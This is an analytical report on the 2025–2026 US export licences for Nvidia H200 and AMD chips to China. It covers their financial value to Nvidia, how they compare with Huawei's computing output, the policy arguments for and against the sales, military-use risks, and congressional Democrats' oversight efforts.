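The Nvidia chips that BIS had licensed for China by May 2026 were worth up to about $15.7 billion. Nvidia's revenue in the previous quarter was more than five times that, and the company had already left sales of data-centre chips to China out of its forecasts. Huang valued the Chinese market as a whole at $50 billion a year.

### What China used to be worth to Nvidia

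Reuters reported on 14 May that China once provided 13 percent of Nvidia's revenue. Nvidia's newer accounts show a larger share because, since late 2025, the company has assigned revenue to the country where the customer is headquartered. The 13 percent figure probably comes from an older method. The first three rows below use figures from Nvidia's annual report, reproduced in edgar.tools' *Segment Information*, and the last row uses Nvidia's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its report for the quarter to 26 April.

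| Period | Revenue from customers headquartered in China | Total revenue | China's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year to January 2024 | $12.3 billion | $60.9 billion | 20% |
| Year to January 2025 | $25.0 billion | $130.5 billion | 19% |
| Year to January 2026 | $19.7 billion | $215.9 billion | 9% |
| Quarter to April 2026 | $4.6 billion | $81.6 billion | 6% |

A customer's chips may end up outside the country where it has its headquarters. If Lenovo buys a graphics chip for a laptop it sells in Germany, the sale presumably counts as Chinese. Nvidia could also still ship gaming and workstation chips to China, because the export controls did not cover them. This is how it could report $4.6 billion of "Chinese" revenue for a quarter in which it shipped no Hopper data-centre chips to China. A year earlier, Hopper shipments to China alone had come to $4.6 billion.

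Fortune (2026) reported that Nvidia's data-centre business, which includes the H200, was still getting no revenue from China in May. This fits Huang's remark that Nvidia's once dominant share there had fallen to practically nothing.

Huang's $50 billion estimate warrants more caution. Reuters presented it as the size of China's AI market in 2026, and Fortune as what the market could generate in a year, which might mean revenue for Nvidia. If it does, the estimate is twice what Nvidia earned from all its Chinese customers in its best year, gaming chips included. Nvidia was also arguing for looser controls, so it had an interest in a high estimate. But the figure isn't absurd, because Chinese companies had ordered more than two million H200s by December 2025, and those orders would have been worth over $54 billion, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

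### What the licences were worth

That estimate assumes a price of about $27,000 per chip, which Reuters reported in December from anonymous sources and repeated in January, in The Standard's *Nvidia requires full upfront payment for H200 chips in China sources say*. At that price, a buyer's full allocation of 75,000 chips comes to:

75,000 × $27,000 ≈ $2.03 billion

25 percent share: about $0.51 billion

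For all the chips that BIS had licensed Nvidia to sell by 11 May, assuming they were all H200s:

579,868 × $27,000 ≈ $15.66 billion

25 percent share: about $3.91 billion

These figures are ceilings at the assumed price rather than forecasts, because a licence didn't guarantee an order or a delivery. The 25 percent figures also assume that customs values each chip at its full sale price. Sales in the autumn quarter, after deliveries had begun, were $2.4 billion, about 15 percent of the ceiling.

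The price estimate could be too high or too low, and each $1,000 difference per chip would change the value of Nvidia's licences by about $580 million. A very large customer might get a discount, but some buyers in China seemed willing to pay more. Tom's Hardware reported that, with legal imports blocked, resellers valued servers containing eight H200s at 50 percent above their official Chinese list price.

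Nvidia warned investors that it might not be able to pass on "all or any of the tariff" to its customers. Even so, it would probably have made a good profit. Its gross margin across all products was about 75 percent, meaning that a product sold for $27,000 costs roughly $6,750 to make. If the H200 is typical, and Nvidia paid the whole tariff itself on the full price:

$27,000 − $6,750 (production) − $6,750 (tariff) = $13,500

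If Nvidia paid the tariff, it would keep half the chip's price instead of three-quarters. If the customer paid it, the chip would cost them $33,750. The H200's actual production cost is not public, but it would have to be several times higher than assumed here for the tariff to make sales unprofitable.

### How much did this matter to Nvidia?

In the quarter to 26 April 2026, Nvidia's revenue averaged about $900 million a day. A full allocation of 75,000 chips was worth a little over two days of revenue, and all of Nvidia's H200 licences together were worth about 17 days. During the same quarter, Nvidia spent $20.2 billion buying back its own shares, more than it could have earned by selling every H200 it had a licence for.

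Nvidia was growing very quickly without China. In February, it forecast revenue of $78.0 billion for the coming quarter, assuming no sales of data-centre computing chips in China, and its actual revenue was $81.6 billion. In May, it made the same assumption and forecast $91.0 billion for the quarter to July, plus or minus 2 percent. That margin is about $1.8 billion either way, so Nvidia could have sold one customer almost its full allocation and stayed within its forecast range. Revenue for that quarter was $96.2 billion. Nvidia then forecast $108.0 billion for the autumn quarter, again assuming no such sales in China.

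Nvidia may have expected some sales to China even though its forecasts left them out. Excluding them was prudent because they depended on two governments, and investors were unlikely to object if some revenue did arrive. Nvidia had also faced a similar situation with the H20. In August 2025, a few of its Chinese customers had licences for that chip, but the company had no H20 sales to China to report for the previous quarter, according to Fortune (2025).

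The long-term stakes are harder to quantify. Nvidia told investors that its exclusion from China had helped competitors build their own communities of developers and customers, which they could use to challenge it worldwide. If so, the cost could eventually be much larger than the lost sales. The concern is plausible, since Nvidia's customers stay partly because they have written their software for its chips. But Nvidia may have overstated the risk, as companies tend to be thorough when they list risks for investors, and it was also making this argument to politicians.

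### The risk of making chips for China

Nvidia had already lost a lot of money on the H20. After the US government began requiring a licence for the chip in April 2025, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for H20 stock and purchase commitments, almost as much as the $4.6 billion of H20s it sold that quarter (Nvidia, 2025). According to Nvidia's *NVDA Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), the government allowed no grace period for selling existing stock, and another $2.5 billion of H20s could not ship before the quarter ended. The company said at the time that the H20 had no market outside China. It later sold some H20 stock elsewhere, but Fortune put the benefit in the following quarter at only $180 million.

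The H200 was a much safer product to hold in stock because Nvidia had designed it for customers everywhere and could sell the chips to others if China refused them. The main danger was delay, because the longer Nvidia held the H200s while waiting for Beijing's decision, the less other customers were likely to pay for them. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips already made up most of the systems it was shipping, and their successor, Rubin, was due in the second half of its financial year.

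Nvidia's original plan limited this risk. It told Chinese clients that it aimed to ship the first 40,000 to 80,000 chips from existing stock by mid-February 2026 and open orders for new production capacity in the second quarter, according to LexisNexis' *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February*. The first batch would have been worth roughly $1.1 billion to $2.2 billion, and Nvidia could have seen whether Chinese customs accepted it before making many more chips.

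Demand from China put pressure on that plan. To fill every order it had by December, Nvidia would have had to make about 1.3 million chips beyond those in stock. If each cost $6,750 to make, the total would have been nearly $9 billion. By the end of that month, Nvidia had reportedly asked TSMC to expand production. But the licences it held in May covered fewer chips than it had in stock in December. If it still had most of that stock, any large new production run for China would have risked making chips that Nvidia could not get licences to sell or that Beijing would not let firms buy.

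Nvidia has not disclosed how many H200s it made after restarting production in March. Its accounts up to April contain no sign of a loss like the one on the H20. Total inventory rose from $21.4 billion to $25.8 billion over the quarter, but most of the increase was in raw materials and unfinished products. Finished goods rose by only about $0.4 billion. Charges for excess stock and purchase commitments came to $1.1 billion across all products, compared with $5.3 billion a year earlier, when they included the H20.

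Making new H200s also used TSMC capacity that could have gone to newer chips, which probably had buyers already waiting. Nvidia could lose money this way even if it never wrote off an H200.

### Did customers have to pay in advance?

Reuters reported in January that Nvidia was demanding full payment in advance for H200s, which would have protected Nvidia by shifting the risk to its customers. Nvidia denied this. Under those terms, a buyer that paid $2 billion for 75,000 chips could have had its money tied up for months while Beijing decided whether to admit them.

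Nvidia's balance sheet gives some support to the denial. On 26 April, Nvidia held only $297 million in advance payments from all customers for all products. Even if all of it was for H200s, it would have covered just 11,000 of them. The "many" purchase orders Huang mentioned in March therefore can't have come with full payment, unless they were very small or a distributor such as Lenovo was holding the money. Nvidia may still have asked for advance payment in January and been refused, or it may have dropped the demand once Beijing restricted imports.

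If customers had not paid, they could presumably cancel more easily, and Nvidia carried most of the risk. This makes the size of the Chinese order book in December weaker evidence of demand, because a company that expects rationing and has paid nothing has good reason to order more than it needs.

### Who stood to gain or lose most?

Nvidia had the most money at stake, but AMD may have had more to gain for its size. AMD is a far smaller company, and it held licences for 300,000 chips. The price of its MI325X is not as well reported as the H200's, but at the H200's price those licences would have been worth $8.1 billion.

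On the same assumption, the US Treasury could have collected about $2.0 billion from AMD's chips, on top of the $3.9 billion from Nvidia's. The total, $5.9 billion, is roughly a tenth of one percent of annual federal revenue. The money helped Trump present the sales as a good deal for taxpayers, but it was too small to be a strong reason for the policy by itself.

The Chinese companies were probably less worried about the price than about not getting the chips. They could spend some of their H200 money with Huawei and other Chinese suppliers, but those suppliers were already struggling to make enough chips.

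Chinese companies could also spend the money on renting computing power abroad, often on Nvidia's chips. Nvidia then still made a sale, but to the foreign data centre, and it didn't have to pay the 25 percent. Its real loss from the stalled licences in spring 2026 was therefore probably well below $15.7 billion.

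## Would H200 sales have strengthened China's AI or protected the US lead?

The H200 sales BIS had licensed by May 2026 would probably have helped China's AI companies considerably while reducing the US lead only slightly. The licences covered about two-thirds as much computing power as Huawei is likely to produce in 2026, but Nvidia ships that much in about nine days.

Supporters expected the sales to keep Chinese developers using American technology and to take customers from Huawei. Both gains depended on Beijing letting the chips in freely, which it showed little sign of doing.

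### The case for selling

Huang's main argument is about software. Chinese companies publish many of their AI models for anyone to use, and businesses in America, Europe and South-East Asia soon adopt them. If developers have built a model to run on Nvidia's chips, the businesses that adopt it will tend to want those chips too. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Accelerated Computing* (2026), he said that half of the world's AI researchers come from China and that the presence of American technology there is probably the industry's biggest strategic issue.

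In April, The Information reported that DeepSeek's next model, V4, would run on a new Huawei chip. Huang warned that China would overtake the United States if developers built future models around Chinese hardware and those models spread abroad, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia's Huang warns DeepSeek running on Huawei chips would be 'horrible'*.

Sacks focused more on Huawei's sales, saying the idea behind selling "lagging" chips was that "you can take market share away from Huawei", according to Advisor Perspectives' *China Rejecting Nvidia's H200 Chips* (2025), reprinting a Bloomberg story. Tom's Hardware's *White House U-turn on Nvidia H200 AI accelerator exports* reports that White House officials had considered options ranging from selling China no AI chips to flooding the market to "overwhelm" Huawei.

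Lutnick made the argument about dependence most bluntly in July 2025, when he said of the H20 that he wanted to sell China enough for its developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack". Rabello (2025), in *Lutnick*, also quotes him as ranking the H20 about fourth among Nvidia's chips. The H200 is much more powerful than the H20, but in April 2026 Lutnick still told senators that "we are not selling our best chips to China under any circumstance". Coons replied that these were "incredibly powerful chips that they don't otherwise have access to", the Washington Examiner reported.

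*Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025) makes the fullest written case for the sales. It was published by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank whose supporters include corporations. ITIF argues that the sales would pay for American research into new chips, and it opposed the government's 25 percent share for that reason. It also argues that China can compete without the H200, because the country has plenty of data centres and electricity and Huawei can link large numbers of weaker chips together.

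The argument that H200 revenue would help fund research is weak in Nvidia's case. The company spent more buying back its own shares in one quarter than all its H200 licences were worth, so it was not short of money to pay engineers. AMD, a much smaller company, might have had more use for the revenue.

Some people with less at stake also supported selling. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* recommends letting Nvidia and AMD sell China highly capable chips, though not their best, so that Chinese companies have less reason to invest in their own.

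### The case against

McGuire, a critic of the sales, argues in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that China trails the United States only in computing power, and equals or surpasses it in data, research talent, algorithms, applications and electricity. The computing power needed to train a leading model has grown about 4.2-fold a year since 2018, so a country short of chips falls further behind unless it can increase its supply very quickly.

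McGuire compared Huawei's published plans with Nvidia's. Even with assumptions he considered very generous to Huawei, he estimated that it produced about 5 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2025 and would produce 2 percent as much in 2027. He concluded that the controls were working and that the administration had no Chinese rival to worry about.

David Feith of the Hudson Institute, another think tank, objected to judging the policy by Nvidia's sales in China. In *AI and the American Dream*, Feith (2026) told a Senate committee that the United States should want its chips, cloud services and AI models to succeed worldwide, and that more Nvidia chips would make Chinese companies stronger competitors in every market outside China.

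The House Select Committee on the CCP also thought that total computing power mattered more than the speed of any single Huawei system, and put the American share of the world's AI computing at roughly 75 percent. In August 2025 it had proposed selling China chips only slightly better than those China could make in quantity, while limiting China's total computing power to 10 percent of America's (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025).

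Three research institutes estimated the effects of H200 sales. Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) considered unlimited sales. CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS)'s *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* considered the maximum sales allowed under the January rule's 50 percent cap.

| Source | Sales assumed | Estimated effect |
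|---|---|---|
| Institute for Progress | No limit | US lead in computing power produced in 2026 falls from 21–49 times to 1.2–6.7 times |
| McGuire | 3 million H200s in 2026 | More computing power than China could make for itself in a year until 2028 or 2029 |
| CNAS | Equivalent of 890,000 H200s | More than twice China's own output in 2026 |
| IAPS | About 890,000 chips | China's processing power rises by over 250% on its projected 2026 level |

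The most alarming results assume sales volumes that BIS never approved. McGuire's figure of three million H200s is about five times the number in Nvidia's licences. The Carnegie Endowment wrote in December 2025 that the most important question was whether the United States would sell China a few hundred thousand such chips or several million. By May 2026, the number BIS had approved was much closer to the lower figure.

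### How much computing power did the licences cover?

The simplest way to compare different chips is to add up their total processing performance (TPP). If all the chips in Nvidia's licences were H200s and every one reached China, they would come to:

579,868 × 15,800 ≈ 9.2 billion TPP

The example leaves out AMD's 300,000 chips because the 50 percent cap might have blocked most of them. CNAS estimated that AMD's worldwide sales of the MI325X by the end of 2025 were equivalent to only 97,000 H200s, and assumed that American customers had bought about 85 percent of them. On those figures, AMD could send China the equivalent of about 41,000 H200s under the cap, unless its American sales grew a lot in 2026.

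For Chinese output, the best recent estimate comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing power. Its median estimate is that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, with the combined TPP of 880,000 H100s. An H100 has the same TPP as an H200, so:

880,000 × 15,800 ≈ 13.9 billion TPP

Nvidia's licences come to 66 percent of that. Huawei is by far China's largest chipmaker, but not its only one. McGuire estimated that Cambricon, one of Huawei's main Chinese rivals, might add about 12 percent to Huawei's total.

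Epoch AI estimates that about 510,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips depend on foreign memory that the company stockpiled or smuggled in. The other 990,000 are versions of the new Ascend 950, each with a total processing performance (TPP) of about 8,000, for a combined 7.9 billion. The H200s licensed for sale to Chinese firms have a combined TPP 16 percent higher.

The American stock of AI chips is much larger. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Google owned the equivalent of about 5 million H100s at the end of 2025, roughly a quarter of the world total, which implies a total of about 20 million. Five American companies (Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle) together owned over 70 percent of the total, and Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent.

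| | Equivalent in H100s or H200s | TPP | Nvidia's licences as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's licences for China | 579,868 | 9.2 billion | 100% |
| Huawei's output in 2026 | 880,000 | 13.9 billion | 66% |
| The same, without foreign memory | 500,000 | 7.9 billion | 116% |
| Chinese companies' legal stock, end of 2025 | 1 million | 16 billion | 58% |
| Five US companies' stock, end of 2025 | 14 million | 221 billion | 4% |
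| Nvidia's output in 2026 | 23 million | 363 billion | 2.5% |

The American figure is rough because it leaves out smaller owners and includes data centres those five companies run abroad. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported a lower world total in January, which would raise the licences' share of the American stock to between 5 and 6 percent.

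The figure for China's stock excludes smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is more than the total number of chips covered by Nvidia's licences.

TPP also overstates the performance of Huawei's chips. McGuire notes that DeepSeek's researchers found the Ascend 910C performed only 60 percent as well as an H100, although its TPP is nearly 80 percent as high. In memory bandwidth, the H200s would add about 72 percent of what Huawei's 2026 chips provide, which is similar to the result for TPP.

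Nvidia produces about 26 times as much computing power as Huawei in 2026. If all the licensed H200s went to China, Nvidia's total would be about 16 times China's. A single set of licences would therefore narrow the gap substantially, but it would remain very large.

### How fast can Huawei expand?

Huawei has grown faster than many critics expected. Epoch AI now estimates its 2025 output at 800,000 AI chips, four times the maximum Kessler had given Congress. McGuire's most generous scenario also used 800,000, mainly to show that even an implausibly large output would not be enough. Huawei's 2026 figure of 1.5 million chips is between his middle estimate of one million and his high estimate of two million.

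His conclusion has proved more accurate than his estimates of output. Nvidia's chips have improved so much that Huawei's share is still below 4 percent, close to what he predicted for 2026. The Ascend 950 has a lower TPP than the 910C it replaces. Epoch AI thinks Huawei made the processor smaller because SMIC would produce too many faulty large ones.

The next two years may be harder for Huawei because China's stockpile of foreign high-bandwidth memory is due to run out in 2026, and Chinese suppliers are only beginning to produce their own in quantity. Processors are less of a problem. SemiAnalysis calculates in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* that SMIC could make tens of millions of Ascend dies, the bare pieces of silicon, in a year if it made nothing else. If Huawei has only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Epoch AI expects it to produce the equivalent of about one million H100s in 2028,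 or 1 percent of Nvidia's output. On very optimistic assumptions about memory, Huawei could produce the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030.

This matters for Sacks's argument because an H200 takes business from Huawei only if Huawei could have sold a chip in its place. Tom's Hardware reported that Huawei expected $12 billion in AI chip revenue in 2026. Nvidia's licences could have been worth $15.7 billion, so losing the licensed customers would have hurt Huawei badly. But Chinese demand was well above what Huawei could make, so the Institute for Progress expected H200s to add to China's computing power without replacing many Chinese chips.

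ITIF, by contrast, says China has a surplus of computing capacity, with about a quarter of the world total. That figure seems to describe data centres in general, most of which do not contain advanced AI chips. A surplus is also hard to reconcile with ITIF's remark that Chinese companies strongly want the H200, or with Feith's evidence that executives at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have complained of shortages.

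Huawei had few sales to lose to Nvidia in 2026, but Sacks may turn out to be right later. If Chinese memory production grows as quickly as the optimists expect, Huawei could have chips to spare by the end of the decade, and competition from Nvidia would then hurt it.

### Would Chinese developers stay on Nvidia's software?

Moving away from Nvidia is difficult. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. A Reuters report cited by The Next Web suggested that DeepSeek had trained V4 on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, although the finished model was to run on Huawei's.

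So Huang is right that Chinese developers prefer Nvidia when they have a choice. But Epoch AI thinks CANN, Huawei's equivalent of CUDA, could get much better if they had to use it.

But the Chinese government, not the developers, decided whether to accept the chips. A policy of making Chinese companies dependent on American chips cannot work very well if their government recognises the aim and can block it. Days after Trump's announcement, Sacks admitted that Beijing had "figured that out" and was turning the chips away to protect Huawei. By June, Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026) had concluded that American companies would no longer dominate China's chip market.

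Before the H200 decision, CNAS's *Selling AI Chips Won't Keep China Hooked on U.S. Technology* (2025) predicted that chip sales were unlikely to create lasting dependence. Bresnick (2026), in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, calls the idea that China will stay dependent "a reassuring story".

Huang accepts that Beijing is blocking the sales, but blames American export controls for making this possible. He told Stratechery that while Nvidia was out of the Chinese market, Huawei had a record year and five or six Chinese AI chip companies went public. Tom's Hardware's *Jensen says Nvidia now has 'zero percent' market share in China* quotes him as saying that the export policy "has already largely backfired". Two Republican committee chairmen disagree. They concluded from a classified briefing in April that the controls had strengthened America's advantage, according to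 a statement published by the House Intelligence Committee.

Feith argues that Beijing would have tried to replace Nvidia anyway. China built up its own high-speed rail, solar, battery and electric car industries without comparable American controls. Feith seems right about Beijing's intentions, but Huang may still be right about the pace of replacement.

Even if controls sped up Huawei's progress, offering the H200 in 2026 could not undo it. Beijing could allow in enough chips to help its AI companies while keeping most of the market for Huawei. Emerging Technology Observatory's *Acceleration or Autonomy?* describes a Chinese debate between people who want the best foreign chips now and people who put self-reliance first. A small, controlled supply of H200s would give both groups much of what they want while creating very little Chinese dependence on US chips.

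Beijing's reluctance is also hard for the critics to explain, because turning down more than half a million good chips seems strange if computing power was China's greatest weakness. McGuire thought Beijing's earlier refusal of the H20 was almost certainly a negotiating tactic to get something better. Feith suggests that some officials were holding out for Blackwell, or that Chinese companies were already getting better chips through smuggling, foreign purchases and rented computing.

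Rented computing made it easier for Beijing to wait, and it also weakens Lutnick's argument. A Chinese developer renting Nvidia chips in Malaysia was already using Nvidia's software, so the United States did not need to allow H200 sales to China to keep that developer on it.

### Would American customers lose chips?

The January rule forbids sales that delay American orders, but CNAS doubts that Nvidia could honestly promise that selling newly built chips to China would cause no delay. TSMC's chief executive had said its advanced capacity was "about three times short" of demand. SK Hynix, which makes about 60 percent of the world's high-bandwidth memory, had sold its entire supply through 2026. Micron, an American memory maker, could meet only half to two-thirds of its main customers' demand.

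Huang did not claim to have much room to expand production either. Asked in March what was holding back the industry, he said the limits were "probably close on everything" and that "you couldn't double anything, really". He was more worried about finding enough buildings with power for the chips, and a shortage of those would make lost chip production matter a little less.

Selling China the H200s already in stock would have done American companies little harm, because, as CNAS notes, American purchases had levelled off as buyers moved to newer chips. That stock reportedly exceeded the number of H200s covered by Nvidia's May licences. Companies in allied countries might have wanted some of it, but the rule does not protect their orders.

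For new chips, the trade-off is real and can be estimated. An H200 contains one large processor die and six stacks of high-bandwidth memory. A Blackwell chip has two dies and eight stacks. If TSMC's capacity is the limit, and the dies take up about the same amount of it, the materials for 579,868 H200s would make half as many B200s:

289,934 × 36,000 ≈ 10.4 billion TPP

If memory is the limit, and the stacks are interchangeable, they would make three-quarters as many:

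434,901 × 36,000 ≈ 15.7 billion TPP

The H200s have 9.2 billion units of computing power, so American customers would lose between 1.1 and 1.7 times as much computing power as China gained. Institute for Progress' *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the rule could permit exports of up to a million chips, which is more than Nvidia had in stock. The argument that sales to China displace chips for American customers gets much stronger once sales exceed that stock.

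### Does an older chip still matter?

Nvidia had newer chips than the H200 when Trump made his decision, but the Institute for Progress found that 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented AI clusters in December 2025 still relied mainly on Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200. The institute estimated that a Chinese company could use H200s to build a training system as powerful as an American one for about 50 percent more money, an extra cost Beijing could easily subsidise.

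The comparison became less favourable to the H200 during 2026. American companies were installing Blackwell chips in very large numbers, and the total computing power of AI chips sold was doubling every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. In the third quarter, Broadcom shipped Google-designed chips equivalent to 2 million H100s, more than three times the total in Nvidia's China licences.

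If exports stay fixed while American computing grows at its usual pace, the American lead will widen even with the sales, as CNAS acknowledges. But it also expected chipmakers to use the H200 decision to press for sales of newer chips. Officials would then have to keep refusing requests that looked like small steps beyond what they had already approved.

The limit of 75,000 chips per buyer is about 27 percent of the 280,000 H200s that IAPS estimates DeepSeek would need to match Colossus 2, a giant data centre in Tennessee, as it stood in March. But 75,000 might be enough for DeepSeek to serve around 600 million people a month, since IAPS calculates that 100,000 could in theory let it serve more than 800 million.

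The limited releases also weakened the case for selling, because taking the market from Huawei would have required far more chips than the few tens of thousands the government was releasing at a time.

The House committee's proposed limit of 10 percent gives another way to judge the total. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72 percent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States. If the same share of Nvidia's 2026 output stays there, the American stock will be at least:

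14 million + 0.72 × 23 million ≈ 31 million H100 equivalents

China's legal stock, Huawei's 2026 output and the licensed H200s add up to about 2.5 million, or 8 percent. Including smuggled chips raises the share to about 10 percent. The quantity BIS approved was therefore roughly what the committee had been willing to tolerate. But the H200 was more powerful than the committee wanted, because it has about twice the TPP of the Ascend 950 and the committee wanted to sell China chips only slightly better than Chinese ones.

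### Could the United States keep the chips from China's military?

Licensed buyers may not use H200s for military purposes, but few experts think American officials could enforce that rule. Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, told a House hearing in January that enforcement would be "very, very difficult, if not impossible". Nextgov reported that he expected the chips to help China with nuclear weapons, cyber warfare, drones and influence operations.

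The Chinese military buys a lot of its AI from ordinary companies. Research by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, cited by CNAS, found that nearly three-quarters of the organisations with several military AI contracts were civilian firms that reported no state ownership. IAPS points to dozens of military tenders for tools built on DeepSeek's models. Public procurement records also show the military looking for AI to support battlefield decisions, carry out surveillance and make deepfakes.

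Huang said in May that China already had "more than ample" technology for its national security needs (Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has 'all the chips they need'*). He has a point about the number of chips, since an army running finished models needs far fewer than a company training new ones, and could probably get them from Huawei.

However, Chinese military organisations have repeatedly tried to get Nvidia's chips in particular. *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* (Castro, 2026) cites a report of hundreds of such attempts. These suggest that Chinese substitutes were not good enough for everything the military wanted to do, though Castro, the president of ITIF, still opposes tighter controls.

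China's armed forces would probably benefit more from better commercial models, which they could run on Huawei chips, than from using H200s themselves. The military risk therefore depends largely on how much H200s would improve Chinese AI in general.

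## Why did congressional Democrats oppose the licences, and what could Congress do?

Democrats in Congress opposed the H200 licences mainly because they thought the chips would help China's armed forces. They also objected to the secrecy around the licences, to Huang's personal access to Trump, and to the government's 25 percent share. Several leading Republicans shared their concern about the Chinese military.

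Democrats were in the minority in both houses in 2026, so they could ask questions but could not call a hearing or bring a bill to a vote by themselves. Two of them used ECRA to read the first licence in March, but the law stopped them from saying what was in it. The public saw the licensing figures only in November, when a Republican chairman released them. By early December, Congress was close to passing new chip controls, but these would not ban the H200.

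### What Democrats said in May and June 2026

After hearing Lutnick testify in April that no H200s had gone to China, Coons wrote to him on 5 May to ask how many H200s the department had licensed for China, how many more it planned to license, and how many had shipped (Office of Senator Chris Coons, *Senator Coons investigates Commerce Secretary Lutnick’s statements on Nvidia H200 chip exports*, 2026). He pointed out that Lutnick's testimony seemed to contradict Huang's remarks in March, and gave Lutnick a week to clear this up.

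No reply has become public. Officials had most of the information they needed to answer Coons, because the BIS licence table for the day before his deadline lists 579,868 approved Nvidia chips and no shipments. The department has still not said how many more chips it plans to license.

Chuck Schumer of New York, the Democratic leader in the Senate, responded to the Reuters story on X on 14 May, the day it came out. He called giving China the technology "dangerous" and a threat to the American lead in AI, and accused Trump of selling to companies with military links, according to Benzinga's *Chuck Schumer Says Trump's Plan To Sell AI Chips* (2026). Of the buyers Reuters had named, only Tencent was clearly on the Pentagon's list of such companies at the time. Schumer did not ask the department for anything, and it had already declined to comment on the story.

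On 1 June, just after BIS issued guidance on Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries, Senators Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts and Andy Kim of New Jersey criticised the administration over chips other than the H200. Warren said the department's failure to update its rules "may have inadvertently allowed" the most advanced American chips to reach companies based in China. She wanted Lutnick to testify to the Senate Banking Committee, where she is the senior Democrat. *Sens. Warren and Kim blast Trump* (Alper, 2026) reported that the department did not immediately respond.

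Their statement was mainly about Blackwell chips and did not concern the H200 licences, but it undermined one of the administration's main defences of them. Lutnick had assured senators that China was not getting America's best chips, but Chinese companies might have been buying them abroad.

### How Warren and Meeks got to read the first licence

Democrats had been asking for figures since the week of Trump's announcement. On 12 December 2025, seven Democratic senators, including Warren, Schumer and Kim, sent Lutnick twelve questions in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025). They first asked how many H200s the administration planned to approve, and over what period. They also asked whether Lutnick would license sales to DeepSeek, what position the Justice Department had taken, and which Commerce officials had met Huang.

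The recipient of an ordinary letter like this one, or Coons's, can choose not to answer. Ten days later, Warren and Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, made a request that the department was legally required to meet. They wrote to Kessler under ECRA, asking for the licence applications, approvals, conditions and supporting evidence by 12 January. They also asked him to brief their committees before he approved any H200 licence, according to *House Foreign Affairs Ranking Member Meeks and Warren Invoke Power Under Statute* (Office of Congressman Gregory Meeks, 2025).

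Congressional Democrats used a power in the U.S. Code's *§ 4820. Enforcement*. The Commerce Department must normally keep licensing information from the public, unless the commerce secretary decides that releasing it is in the national interest. But it may not withhold the information from Congress, and it must provide a licence file if the chairman or senior minority member of a committee with jurisdiction asks for it. Members may not disclose anything submitted in confidence unless the full committee decides that keeping it secret is "contrary to the national interest".

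One Democrat on the relevant committee can obtain a licence file, but a majority has to agree before anyone can publish it. In 2026, Warren and Meeks therefore needed Republican votes to publish one.

House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats said the department was nearly two months late with the first file. The first reported licence came about six weeks after the January deadline, which makes part of the delay understandable. But the law covers applications as well as approvals, and Nvidia had presumably applied well before February. The two Democrats apparently did not get the briefing they had asked for in time either, since they received information about the licence only after Nvidia announced it on 25 February.

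On 16 March the two Democrats said that they were "more concerned than ever" after seeing the file. It is hard to judge how much weight this deserves, because both had opposed the sales before reading it and they could not say whether the buyer, the conditions or the number of chips had worried them. Their warning did give other members of Congress a reason to ask for the file.

Congress had already tried to make licensing more visible. A law of August 2025 requires the Commerce Department to report regularly to the House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking committees, giving the applicant, product, buyer, estimated value and decision in each case, and the results of any checks on how buyers use the products. But U.S. Code's *§ 4815. Licensing* limits this to buyers on the department's Entity List or its list of military users. The Pentagon's separate list does not count. The reports would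 therefore have omitted most H200 licences, which could not go to companies on the Entity List.

### How strong were the objections?

The Democrats' strongest evidence on national security came from Trump's own Justice Department. Hours before he announced the sales, prosecutors had described smuggled Nvidia chips, including H200s, as "integral to modern military applications". Warren and the other senators asked Lutnick whether he agreed. The chips are equally useful to an army whether they are smuggled or sold under licence with a tariff paid. However, prosecutors have a reason to stress the danger of smuggled goods, and under a licence BIS at least knows who is supposed to receive the chips.

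Warren and Meeks also quoted ECRA, which makes it American policy to restrict exports that would make a "significant contribution to the military potential" of another country. The same law exempts most export control decisions from the usual judicial review of government agencies, so opponents would find this policy hard to enforce in court, leaving Congress as the main check on BIS.

The Bureau of Industry and Security relied on the security requirements in its January rule. Nvidia told the Associated Press that selling to commercial customers vetted by the Commerce Department "strikes a thoughtful balance", Newsday reported.

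That is a reasonable answer to some of the critics. The December letter asked how Lutnick would keep the chips away from buyers with military links, and better vetting could in principle do that. But Coons objected to sales to "any companies in China" because he believed the Communist Party and the army had too much control over the private sector. If he is right, no licence condition can make the sales safe, whatever the facts about New Matrix and Maginfra.

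The department's position on secrecy was weaker, and secrecy was an odd choice for a policy that Trump had announced on social media. ECRA protects companies' legitimate interest in keeping their orders confidential. But Lutnick could have decided that releasing the figures was in the national interest, and a total for all the licences would have revealed very little about any one customer. He could also have answered Coons in private. By July, Congress did have the department's confidential list of applications, so some members knew the numbers.

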